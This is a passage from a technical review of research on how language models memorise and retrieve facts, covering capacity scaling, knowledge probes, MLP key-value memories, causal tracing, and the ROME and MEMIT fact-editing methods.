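This gives a best ratio of 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and 0.44 when half of them are, so a model with more facts to store needs a larger nonlinear part. At that ratio, a model can recall every random label and still generalise as well as any model of this type trained on squared error.

Facts can still slow down the learning of the rule. Without them, a linear model with a suitable loss function halves its error each time the number of examples doubles. When some labels are random, the models in the study appear to need about four times as many examples to halve their error, although an ideal learner would still need only twice as many.

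Farné and colleagues also tested models on photographs, where they had to learn a rule separating cats from dogs and memorise random labels for cars. Models with fixed features showed a similar trade-off. Deeper networks that learned their own features generalised better without forgetting the random labels. The researchers describe their problem as minimal and not meant to capture real language, so its numbers can't be applied to Llama. But it shows that a network can use one set of weights for both jobs while the rule and the exceptions depend on different components of its features. It may therefore still be possible to separate the two jobs in some other way, such as by direction in weight space, as Goodfire hopes to do.

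### Competition between common and rare tasks

A language model has many rules to learn, and some come up far more often than others. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies how these rules compete for neurons. It starts with a simple network that learns a mixture of tasks, each needing several features. It proves that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance within that task.

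Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and each task's features have importances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05, which puts it fifth overall. A network with room for four features will represent only the common task's features, even though it could easily represent the rare task's.

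During training, the competition appears as forgetting. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presented it in a concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Small networks learned a little from each batch, but updates for the common tasks overwrote it before the next one. Large networks soon learned the features needed for the common tasks, which then produced only weak updates, so what the networks learned about the rare task built up.

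Huang and colleagues then tested this on language models, training OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text. They inserted two artificial tasks into the text, comparison and modular addition, using 100 arbitrary tokens as the numbers. Each task had 10,000 possible questions, half of which they held back for testing. Larger models learned the tasks even when examples appeared less often, and they also answered held-back questions, so they had learned more than a list of answers. In the neurons most involved in the comparison task, updates from ordinary text often conflicted with the direction the task needed in the 20-million-parameter model, but were almost perpendicular to it in the billion-parameter model.

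This counts against the idea that small models lose only facts. Rare skills compete for the same neurons, so a small model trained on ordinary text may lack them too. A small core may still be possible, because the small models could have represented these tasks, and Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent may be more efficient than making the model larger. But the training data for Karpathy's core would have to include every desired skill often enough. Huang and colleagues did not test very large models or models trained for unusually long.

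They also argue that memory can help a model to generalise, because examples that stay in the weights longer can accumulate until the model learns a rule from them. Goedecke worried that removing stored examples would damage the techniques learned from them. The OLMo results support his view of how models acquire a technique, but don't show whether a model still needs the examples after learning it.

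### Obscure questions for real models

The experiments with invented data used small models, but Li's knowledge probes cover models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. He designed the probes to test the factual part of a model separately from its procedural and linguistic parts. He collected 1,400 questions, many about the founding years of institutions or the work of little-known computer scientists, and sorted them into seven tiers of 200 according to which of six "landmark" models of increasing size could answer them. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model can answer it and the second cannot. The seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six can answer.

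In the revised version of his paper, Li fitted a straight line to the results of 93 open models with known sizes:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

Each tenfold increase in model size adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy, and the fitted line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Storage grows in proportion to size, but accuracy grows more slowly. Li's explanation is that a few facts appear very often in text and a vast number appear rarely, so each further gain in accuracy requires storing many more facts.

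For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation, and the parameters active on each token for only 41%. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that such models store facts across all their experts. In *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) attribute part of the gap to the choice of models. Most models in the original version had 10 to 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow to reveal much of a trend. When Li predicted the sizes of models he had left out, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones, a much smaller difference.

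Li's most important result is that models of a fixed size have gained almost no factual recall over time. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores on his questions at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. They would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if the Densing Law's rapid growth in capability per parameter extended to facts. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends heavily on reasoning, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC reanalysed the original data in several ways, allowing for differences between vendors and between model families, and also found almost no gain in factual recall. They add that the Densing Law was never meant to cover recall of facts.

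"No gain" is slightly too strong, however. Doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points on Li's scale. At the top of his confidence interval, models of a fixed size would gain that much in about 14 months. His data rule out anything close to the Densing Law for facts, but not slower progress.

Li also used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores, and criticism of this use was more damaging. His original scoring subtracted marks for wrong answers. Sturb and LawrenceC found that his code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it did not. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and so exaggerated the size estimates for large ones. They also judged 131 questions, or 9.4%, to be ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers had the same name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7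 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, but they did not trust that figure either.

Replying to their post, Li wrote that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" for now. His revised version drops 89 of the questions and the penalty for wrong answers. It puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The ranges generally run from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. Sturb and LawrenceC still think the basic idea is sound.

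The new scoring counts a refusal to answer as ignorance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%, and Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower overall. Li thinks caution explains most of the difference. If so, the scores of cautious models understate how much they have stored.

A model may also fail to learn a fact that it had room for. Li compared questions about the names of places and institutions with questions about when they were founded. For places and institutions with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got 73% of the names right but only 47% of the years. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Text about a famous bridge often repeats its name but rarely mentions the year it opened. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model had no room for the fact or that the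 fact appeared too rarely in training, and Li's scores don't show which.

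## How MLP layers look up associations

A language model has to find one stored association among millions when a prompt calls for it, and measurements of capacity don't show how it does this. In the usual account, the MLP layers do most of this retrieval, and each layer is a memory that matches keys to values. The transformer's inventors already mentioned this reading in 2017, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined what the keys and values in a trained model contained.

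### Keys and values

An MLP layer of the original design has two matrices. Each neuron has one row in the first matrix, its key, and one row in the second, its value. Both rows are as long as the residual stream. For an input vector x, the layer computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(x · kᵢ + bᵢ) vᵢ

Here kᵢ, vᵢ and bᵢ are the key, value and bias of neuron i. The product x · kᵢ is large when the input points in the same direction as the key. Each neuron therefore measures how well the input matches its key, and the layer adds that neuron's value to the residual stream in proportion to the match. Geva and colleagues noticed that this is almost the formula for a "neural memory", an earlier design for storing key-value pairs. The only difference is that a neural memory scales its matches to add up to 1.

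An invented MLP layer with three neurons shows how this lookup works. Its input is four numbers, which record whether a name contains "LeBron", "James", "Aaron" and "Judge". Attention has already gathered the whole name at the name's last token. The layer's output is two scores, one for basketball and one for baseball.

| Neuron | Key | Bias | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | −1 | (3, 0) |
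| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1 | (0, 3) |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.2) |

"LeBron James" gives the input (1, 1, 0, 0). Neuron 1 has a match of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Neuron 2 has −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and neuron 3 has 1. The output is (3, 0) + (0.5, 0.2) = (3.5, 0.2), so basketball scores highest. "Aaron Judge" activates only neuron 2 and gives (0, 3). "Aaron James" contains half of each stored name, which is too little to activate neurons 1 and 2, so the output is neuron 3's (0.5, 0.2), which weakly favors basketball based on the surname. The same formula computes all three neurons, even though neurons 1 and 2 are entries in a table and neuron 3 is a narrow rule.

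### The texts that activate a key

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. It has 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 in all. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 texts shared.

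They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted some pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, usually a shared last word. One key in layer 1, for example, responded to texts ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, the texts were more often alike in meaning. The texts for one key in layer 16 were all about television shows but shared little wording. Deleting a text's last word also changed the activation less in the upper layers. The exact figures are uncertain, because a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 texts to count and only one person labelled each key. But an average of 3.6 patterns per key suggests that a neuron is rarely a single table entry.

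To read the values, the researchers multiplied each one by the model's output embeddings, which gives a score for every possible next token. They checked whether the top-scoring token was the one that actually followed the text that best matched the key. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, but the rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with the 0.0004% expected by chance. A few neurons behave much like lookup table entries. One in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and 92% of the 50 texts that activate it most continue with "part", as in "owing in large part".

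However, a layer's output is usually the sum of hundreds of neurons' outputs, whereas an ordinary lookup table returns a single row. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from every individual neuron's top prediction. When a neuron did agree with the layer, the predicted token was a very common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

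### Facts as sums of outer products

If many stored associations share the same weights, how many can fit before they interfere? Theorists have studied this with a simpler memory than an MLP layer, a single matrix. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe how it stores a link from an input vector u to an output vector v. One adds the outer product vuᵀ to the matrix, which is a grid containing every number in v multiplied by every number in u. A matrix W that stores the countries of several cities is the sum of one such grid per city. Multiplying it by the vector for Paris gives

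W u_Paris = v_France (u_Paris · u_Paris) + v_Japan (u_Tokyo · u_Paris) + …

If the vectors have length 1, the first bracket equals 1. The others are close to zero, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Their typical overlap is about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, or 1/128 for a stream as wide as Llama's. The result is therefore the vector for France plus a little noise from every other entry. The matrix is a pure lookup table, even though every weight contributes to every association and none is specific to Paris.

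Ordinary training can produce this structure. Bietti and colleagues proved that if the input and output vectors stay fixed, gradient descent turns a matrix into a weighted sum of outer products, plus a remnant of its random starting values. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives an explicit example in which one matrix holds the log-probability of every token following every other.

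A single matrix can't link the full name "LeBron James" to something that neither half is linked to on its own, because its output for the two halves together is always the sum of its outputs for each. Neuron 1 in the toy layer can, because its bias and ReLU keep its output at zero unless both halves are present. Bietti and colleagues conclude that linking combinations to new outputs needs a nonlinear memory, and they give MLPs as an example.

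Early results on capacity came from Cabannes and colleagues, who looked at memories with many inputs but only a few possible outputs. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) restates their scaling law for the error:

error ≈ T^−(1−1/β) + d^−c

T is the number of training examples, and β describes how quickly associations become rarer down the list. The exponent c depends on the training method and is at best β − 1. With β = 2 and the best method, doubling the length of the vectors halves the error due to limited memory, while halving the error due to limited data takes four times as many examples.

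Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that when every input has its own output, a matrix with d² weights can store close to d² associations, falling short only by logarithmic factors. The same holds for an MLP layer, whose storage grows almost in proportion to its parameters. No method can do much better, because specifying N associations, each with M possible answers, takes N log₂ M bits in total. This gives a theoretical reason why Allen-Zhu and Li had measured a roughly constant number of bits per parameter.

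Nichani and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights. Small models they trained could make up for fewer weights of one kind with more of the other, provided they had enough attention to pick out the relevant words. Theory therefore gives no reason to expect a model to keep all its facts in its MLP layers, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models without MLP layers did store facts.

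Nichani and colleagues proved that, during training, a simplified version of the model first learns which answers go with a type of question and only later which answer goes with which subject. When asked for the capital of France, it would at first name the capital of a random country. A single matrix can therefore learn a narrow rule and then the entries that refine it.

Two groups have since replaced "almost in proportion" with an exact threshold. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived it for a closely related problem in which the associations don't compete for the same outputs. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved it for the original one. In the limit of large matrices, the greatest number of associations p satisfies

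p ln p = d²/2

The plain sum of outer products stores only d²/8 associations because it scores some correct answers much higher than they need and others too low. The best matrix raises the score of every correct answer just above that of its strongest competitor. For d = 16,384, the formula gives 8.4 million associations for the best matrix and 2.3 million for the plain sum.

Picking one of p outputs takes log₂ p bits, so at the threshold the best matrix stores d²/(2 ln 2) bits, or 0.72 bits per weight. That is about a third of the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found in whole transformers. The comparison is rough, because small matrices store somewhat more than the formula predicts and training can also adjust a real model's embeddings. The theory takes the input vectors as given and does not count them. But a model's embedding table has no single vector for a person whose name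 takes several tokens, so the model has to construct one before it can look up anything about that person.

### Assembling a name from its tokens

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, found a way to observe this construction. They gave the model Vicuna 13B the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" and saved the residual stream at the last token, "Wales", after each early layer. A second prompt listed three other subjects, each with a short description, and ended with a placeholder, "x". They replaced the placeholder's vector at the matching layer with the saved one and had the model generate a description of it.

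| Layer | What the model described (paraphrased) | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | One of the UK's countries | Wales |
| 3 | A European country | Wales |
| 4 | A title for queens, whether they reign or are married to a king | Princess of Wales, as a title |
| 5 | A title for the Prince of Wales's wife | Princess of Wales, as a title |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her years of birth and death and her marriage to Prince Charles | Diana |

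The vector at "Wales" incorporates the name backwards, starting with its own token and reaching "Diana" at layer 6. Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test on 200 very popular subjects and 200 obscure ones, comparing the model's descriptions with Wikipedia's. Similarity rose over roughly the first five layers and then slowly fell, perhaps because traces of the placeholder interfered. It was much lower for obscure subjects.

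The experiment shows only that by layer 6 the vector is specific enough for the rest of the model to identify Diana. The vector need not contain the dates of her life, because the layers after the swap may add information about her. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of attention from that of the MLP layers, though Bietti and colleagues' argument about combinations suggests that attention gathers the pieces and an MLP layer recognises the combination.

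Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, cite this example as evidence of waste. They argue that the early layers carry out "an expensive runtime reconstruction of a static lookup table", and that a model would do better to look up common names directly. That description fits the last step, because the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" aren't enough to work out which particular woman they name. It fits the earlier steps less well. Getting from "Wales" to a title and then to the wife of a prince looks more like combining the meanings of words, which would also work for a princess the model had never read about. In Geva and colleagues' account, the keys in the lower layers seemed mostly to detect a text's last word. This example shows that those layers also help build the keys that later lookups need.

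### Specialised value vectors

Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, compared 20 open models to see how far their value vectors specialise in particular subjects. Many of these models, including Llama, have MLP layers with three matrices, and Hong and colleagues treated the first two together as the key. They used ten multiple-choice questions on each of 525 subjects from Wikipedia. For each subject, they found the neurons whose activation differed most between its own questions and 50 questions about other subjects. They then set those neurons to zero in every layer after the fifth and tested the model again. Their specialisation score is

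|accuracy on other subjects − accuracy on this subject| / original accuracy

with both accuracies in the numerator measured after the ablation. They averaged it over ablations of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the neurons.

Models that knew more had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.92 across the 20 models. In the Qwen1.5 family, the score rose from 0.02 at half a billion parameters to 0.18 at 14 billion, while accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Part of this pattern comes from how the score is defined, because a model that knows more can lose more before it is reduced to guessing. If guessing is right 25% of the time and the ablation leaves other subjects untouched, the highest possible score is 0.59 for the small model and 0.70 for the large one. That difference is far too small to explain a ninefold rise. Specialisation also increased with training. In OLMo 2 7B it stayed below 0.1 for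 the first 510,000 steps and then grew, and popular subjects had higher scores than obscure ones.

This gives limited support to the idea that stronger models keep their knowledge in more distinct places. The largest Qwen1.5 model's score of 0.18 corresponds to a gap of about 15 percentage points. The gap was generally widest when Hong and colleagues ablated about a fifth of the neurons. If every subject needed its own fifth, a model would have room for only five subjects, so the neurons for different subjects must overlap heavily. Hong and colleagues also chose the neurons using the same questions they later tested with, so some of those neurons may respond to the wording of the questions.

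To test whether specialisation helps a model, they trained Qwen2-7B further on texts about ten subjects. Adjusting only the most active value vectors raised its accuracy on those subjects from 72% to 77%. Adjusting the same number of randomly chosen vectors gave 71%, and adjusting all the value vectors gave 73%. These differences are consistent with specialisation helping, but they are smaller than the spread the researchers report for each score.

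The specialisation score in this study measures a difference in accuracy and doesn't count parameters. A model could double its score while using as many weights for facts as before. The study therefore gives no value for the factual share in Li's equation, although Li cites it as showing that the proportion of parameters devoted to facts changes predictably with a model's quality.

### A formula that fits every MLP layer

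Li also writes that MLP layers work as key-value memories for facts, citing Geva and colleagues and later studies that traced facts to neurons and edited them. Geva and colleagues' own evidence doesn't establish that these memories store facts. The keys they describe respond to texts that end in "substitutes", mention a range of times or discuss television. These keys cover open-ended groups of texts, so most of them are closer to narrow rules than to associations such as a person's birth date.

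The formula describes any MLP layer, so it can't show whether a particular layer is acting as a lookup table or running an algorithm. Another invented layer has three neurons and no biases, and takes two numbers (a, b) as input.

| Neuron | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | −1 |

For the input (7, 4), the matches are 3, 4 and 0, and the output is 3 + 4 = 7. For (2, 9), they are 0, 9 and 0, and the output is 9. For (−5, −3), only neuron 3 is active, with a match of 3, and the output is −3. The layer returns the larger of any two numbers, so it is an algorithm, even though it has keys and values in the same sense as the layer that stored LeBron James's sport.

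*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* makes a more general point about any linear layer that has learned by gradient descent. Each training example changes the layer's matrix by an outer product of an error signal e and the example's input vector. The trained layer's output for a new input x is therefore

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ (xₜ · x)

where W₀ is the starting matrix and xₜ is the input from training example t. Written this way, the layer is a memory with the training examples as its keys. But the equation holds just as well for a layer that has learned a general rule, since the stored errors can add up to that rule.

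Recent work uses the key-value description more loosely. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) applies it to attention layers too, describing them as short-term memories of the prompt and MLP layers as long-term memories. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls knowledge retrieval "one interpretation" of an MLP layer. Its title compares neurons with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activity into understandable parts. Some neurons, such as the one that detects vertical edges, are easy to interpret but are not table entries.

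A lookup table can be a component of a general procedure. Bietti and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 65 different characters. In each sequence, certain characters, chosen afresh, were always followed by the same character. The models learned to find the earlier occurrence of such a character and copy whatever had followed it, with over 95% accuracy. The circuit that does this, an induction head, works for any repeated character. Bietti and colleagues described its matrices as sums of outer products. One matrix links each position to the position before it, another matches each character to its earlier occurrence, and a third links each character to its own output. The character tables need only 65 entries each, but together they handle all 4,225 possible pairs. Sorting this model's weights by form would therefore count these matrices as storage, even though they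 carry out an algorithm.

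## Whether individual facts have a place in the network

Any MLP layer fits the key-value formula, so the formula can't show which weights hold facts. Researchers have searched for particular facts by changing part of a model and checking whether one fact changes while the rest stay the same, a method they call localization. If localization found, for each fact, a few weights that did nothing else, researchers could count those weights to work out what fraction of the model is lookup table.

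### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks. Given "The capital of Ireland is __", they scored each MLP neuron by its contribution to the probability of "Dublin":

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's usual activation and P is the probability of the right answer. The formula adds up the changes in P as the neuron's activation rises from zero to w̄. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then narrowed these to the ones shared by many different wordings of the fact.

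This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, had almost no neurons in common. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, so some of these neurons seem tied to the relation more than to the individual fact.

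The small number of neurons per fact is partly a choice, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average fell between two and five. The right answer also kept about 71% of its probability without these neurons, so most of its support must come from elsewhere. The neurons also cannot each be exclusive to one fact. The dataset has 27,738 facts, and at 4.13 neurons per fact, the average neuron would have to be shared by three facts.

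Knowledge neurons also control grammar, according to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). A grammar rule applies to an open-ended set of sentences, so finding a few neurons that influence an output is not evidence that the model looked up that output as a single entry.

### Causal tracing on one prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a method for finding the point in a model's computation where a fact becomes available. It uses three kinds of run, shown here with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

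1. The model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save the residual stream at every token and layer. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. The researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
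3. They repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer they put back the vector saved from the first run. The later layers then continue from there.

The third run is repeated for each token at each layer. The tracing effect of a vector is the probability of "Seattle" with that vector restored, minus the probability in the noisy run. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.462, that vector's effect would be 0.461, or half of the probability that the noise removed.

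Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token (for example, "le" in "Needle") at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. They had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, but the effect at this earlier position was a new finding.

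Meng and colleagues then restored only the outputs of particular layers. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They therefore proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

The site is broad, however. Restoring the MLP output of a single layer had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten layers at a time. In a model of GPT-2's design, ten of the 48 MLP layers hold about 14% of all the parameters in the blocks. Tracing also restores activations without changing the weights. The vector at layer 15 contains everything earlier layers have added, so the effect of restoring it doesn't identify which weights supplied the fact.

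Some facts don't follow the pattern. When the model names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", not the last word of the name. The model may have no entry for this product and may instead be using a narrow rule that links anything called Windows to Microsoft.

### Writing new facts into the weights

To test their account, Meng and colleagues tried to change single facts by editing one MLP layer, a method they named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first find the key k, the pattern of neuron activations that the name produces at its last token, averaged over 50 random openings. Next they search for a value v, an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing it takes the Space Needle to be. Finally they change the layer's second matrix, W:

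W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the activations that ordinary text produces, and using its inverse reduces the change along directions that other inputs use heavily. The edit is a single outer product, like each stored link in the memories that Bietti and colleagues describe, and it generally changes every weight in the matrix slightly.

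ROME inserted 7,500 false facts, each into a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL. After every edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did the same for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. On the same test, Dai and colleagues' neuron method made the false answer more probable in only 28.7% of cases.

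The edits also affected the open-ended text the model wrote. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. But ROME changes an association from one input to one output, not the fact in every form. Changing the Space Needle's location, for example, doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

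*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Its version, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The table gives the results of inserting 10,000 false facts into GPT-J.

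| | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when reworded | Still right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Changing an athlete's sport, the kind of fact that Google DeepMind's team studied, was among the hardest edits for every method. MEMIT's edits also reduced accuracy on similar subjects, which shows that new entries interfere with old ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes the same problem when MEMIT inserts facts into GPT-J one at a time. As the edits accumulated, accuracy on similar subjects declined steadily and the model forgot some of the earlier edits, though it forgot almost three times as many with ROME.

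These results are good evidence that a few MLP layers can store thousands of new associations, but it is much less clear that the same layers stored the original ones.

### Overriding a fact without removing it

If an edit worked by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where tracing locates that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each one, applied ROME at nine layers, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the false answer.

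Tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding each fact's tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing within layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

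One weakness of this test is that ROME almost always succeeds. Its average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which leaves little variation between facts for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these tests, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

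An edit to the "wrong" layer can succeed because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. Suppose layer 17 adds 4 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 adds 10 to the score for "Paris". If these are the only two candidates, the model now gives "Paris" a probability of 99.8%. The entry for Seattle is unchanged in layer 17, so undoing the edit would bring the old answer back. Dai and colleagues' method has a similar imbalance, since it subtracts the old answer's embedding from each knowledge neuron's value once and adds the new answer's embedding eight times.

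Hase and colleagues offer this kind of overriding as a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows where a fact could be stored, but the model may have stored the original elsewhere or in several places. Hase and colleagues still think tracing gives useful information about where a fact appears during the computation, and they object only to treating successful edits as confirmation of what tracing finds.

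### Planted and natural memories

Deleting a fact is a better test of where a model stores it than adding a competing one. Chang, Thomason and Jia built two tests for localization methods in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023). In the first, they trained new information into a small, known set of weights and checked whether each method could find those weights. In the second, they took text that a model had memorised in ordinary training, switched off the neurons each method picked out, and measured how much of the text the model could no longer produce.

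In the first test, the researchers chose where the memory was stored, so the right answer is known. Passing it shows that a method can find a memory stored in a particular place, but not that ordinary training stores memories that way. The second test is closer to that question, and its results were mixed. The methods found neurons that contributed to a memorised passage, but removing them often damaged other memorised passages too, according to the summary in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025).

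### Recited passages

Models seem to spread a memorised paragraph more widely than a short fact like the Space Needle's location. The 2024 study by Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts found that certain sequences in the prompt act as triggers for the memorised text. *Guess or Recall?*, by Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, describes the vectors at these triggers as encoding some of the important words to come, while the model fills the gaps using its general ability to write plausible text. No single vector holds the whole paragraph, and without that general ability the triggers would produce only fragments.

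A model can recite some text while storing hardly any of it. Dentan and colleagues examined passages that Pythia models could continue exactly for 32 tokens after reading the first 32. One was drawing code whose labels went up by one each time. It appeared only twice in the training data, but anyone who saw the first few lines could write the next. The researchers call this kind of passage "guess". They use "recall" for passages like another in the training data, part of a news article that appeared 783 times.

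They then trained small neural networks to sort passages using only the language model's attention patterns. The networks could tell guessed, recalled and non-memorised passages apart, scoring at least 89% on each class by a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. An earlier scheme with four classes scored 64.7% on its weakest class. Attention in the lower layers distinguished guessed passages, and attention between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers distinguished recalled ones. So a count of everything a model can recite would include text it produces by continuing a pattern, which is closer to running an algorithm than to looking up an entry in a table.

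In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) looked for memorisation in 20 models from six families. For each memorised passage, they replaced one attention head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how far the output departed from the memorised text. They then compared the most important fifth of heads across passages.

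Within one domain, such as a type of code, the important heads were largely the same from passage to passage, with an average overlap of 58% to 97%, depending on the model. Between domains, the overlap was usually around 20%, compared with 11% for heads picked at random. Very few heads were important in every domain, and the largest Pythia model had none. The pattern of important layers was similar for models in the same family but differed between families, so a location found in one model may not exist in another.

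This is a kind of localization, but of subject matter rather than individual passages. If nearly the same heads matter for every memorised passage in a domain, those heads can't distinguish one passage from another. Chen and colleagues also measured head importance only on memorised passages, so these may be the heads the model needs for any text of that type. Attention heads move information, and the passages themselves could be stored in the MLP layers, which this experiment didn't test.

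### False sums with no single key

Du and colleagues trained models on addition problems, some with wrong answers, so they knew exactly which answers the models had memorised. The models relied on their machinery for addition to produce the memorised answers, and the order of learning fits this. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct answer to nearly all of the problems with false training answers, although it had never seen those correct answers. It began to switch to the false answers only after step 5,000.

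Du and colleagues also tested whether the model looks up each false answer with a fixed key. They argued that if it did, disrupting any part of the key should make the lookup fail. They disabled attention heads that carry particular digits to the position where the model writes the first digit of the answer. Disabling the heads for the thousands digits badly damaged ordinary addition but harmed the memorised answers less. Disabling those for the hundreds digits harmed the memorised answers about as much but hardly affected addition. Each false answer therefore seems to depend on several inputs at once, none of which is essential.

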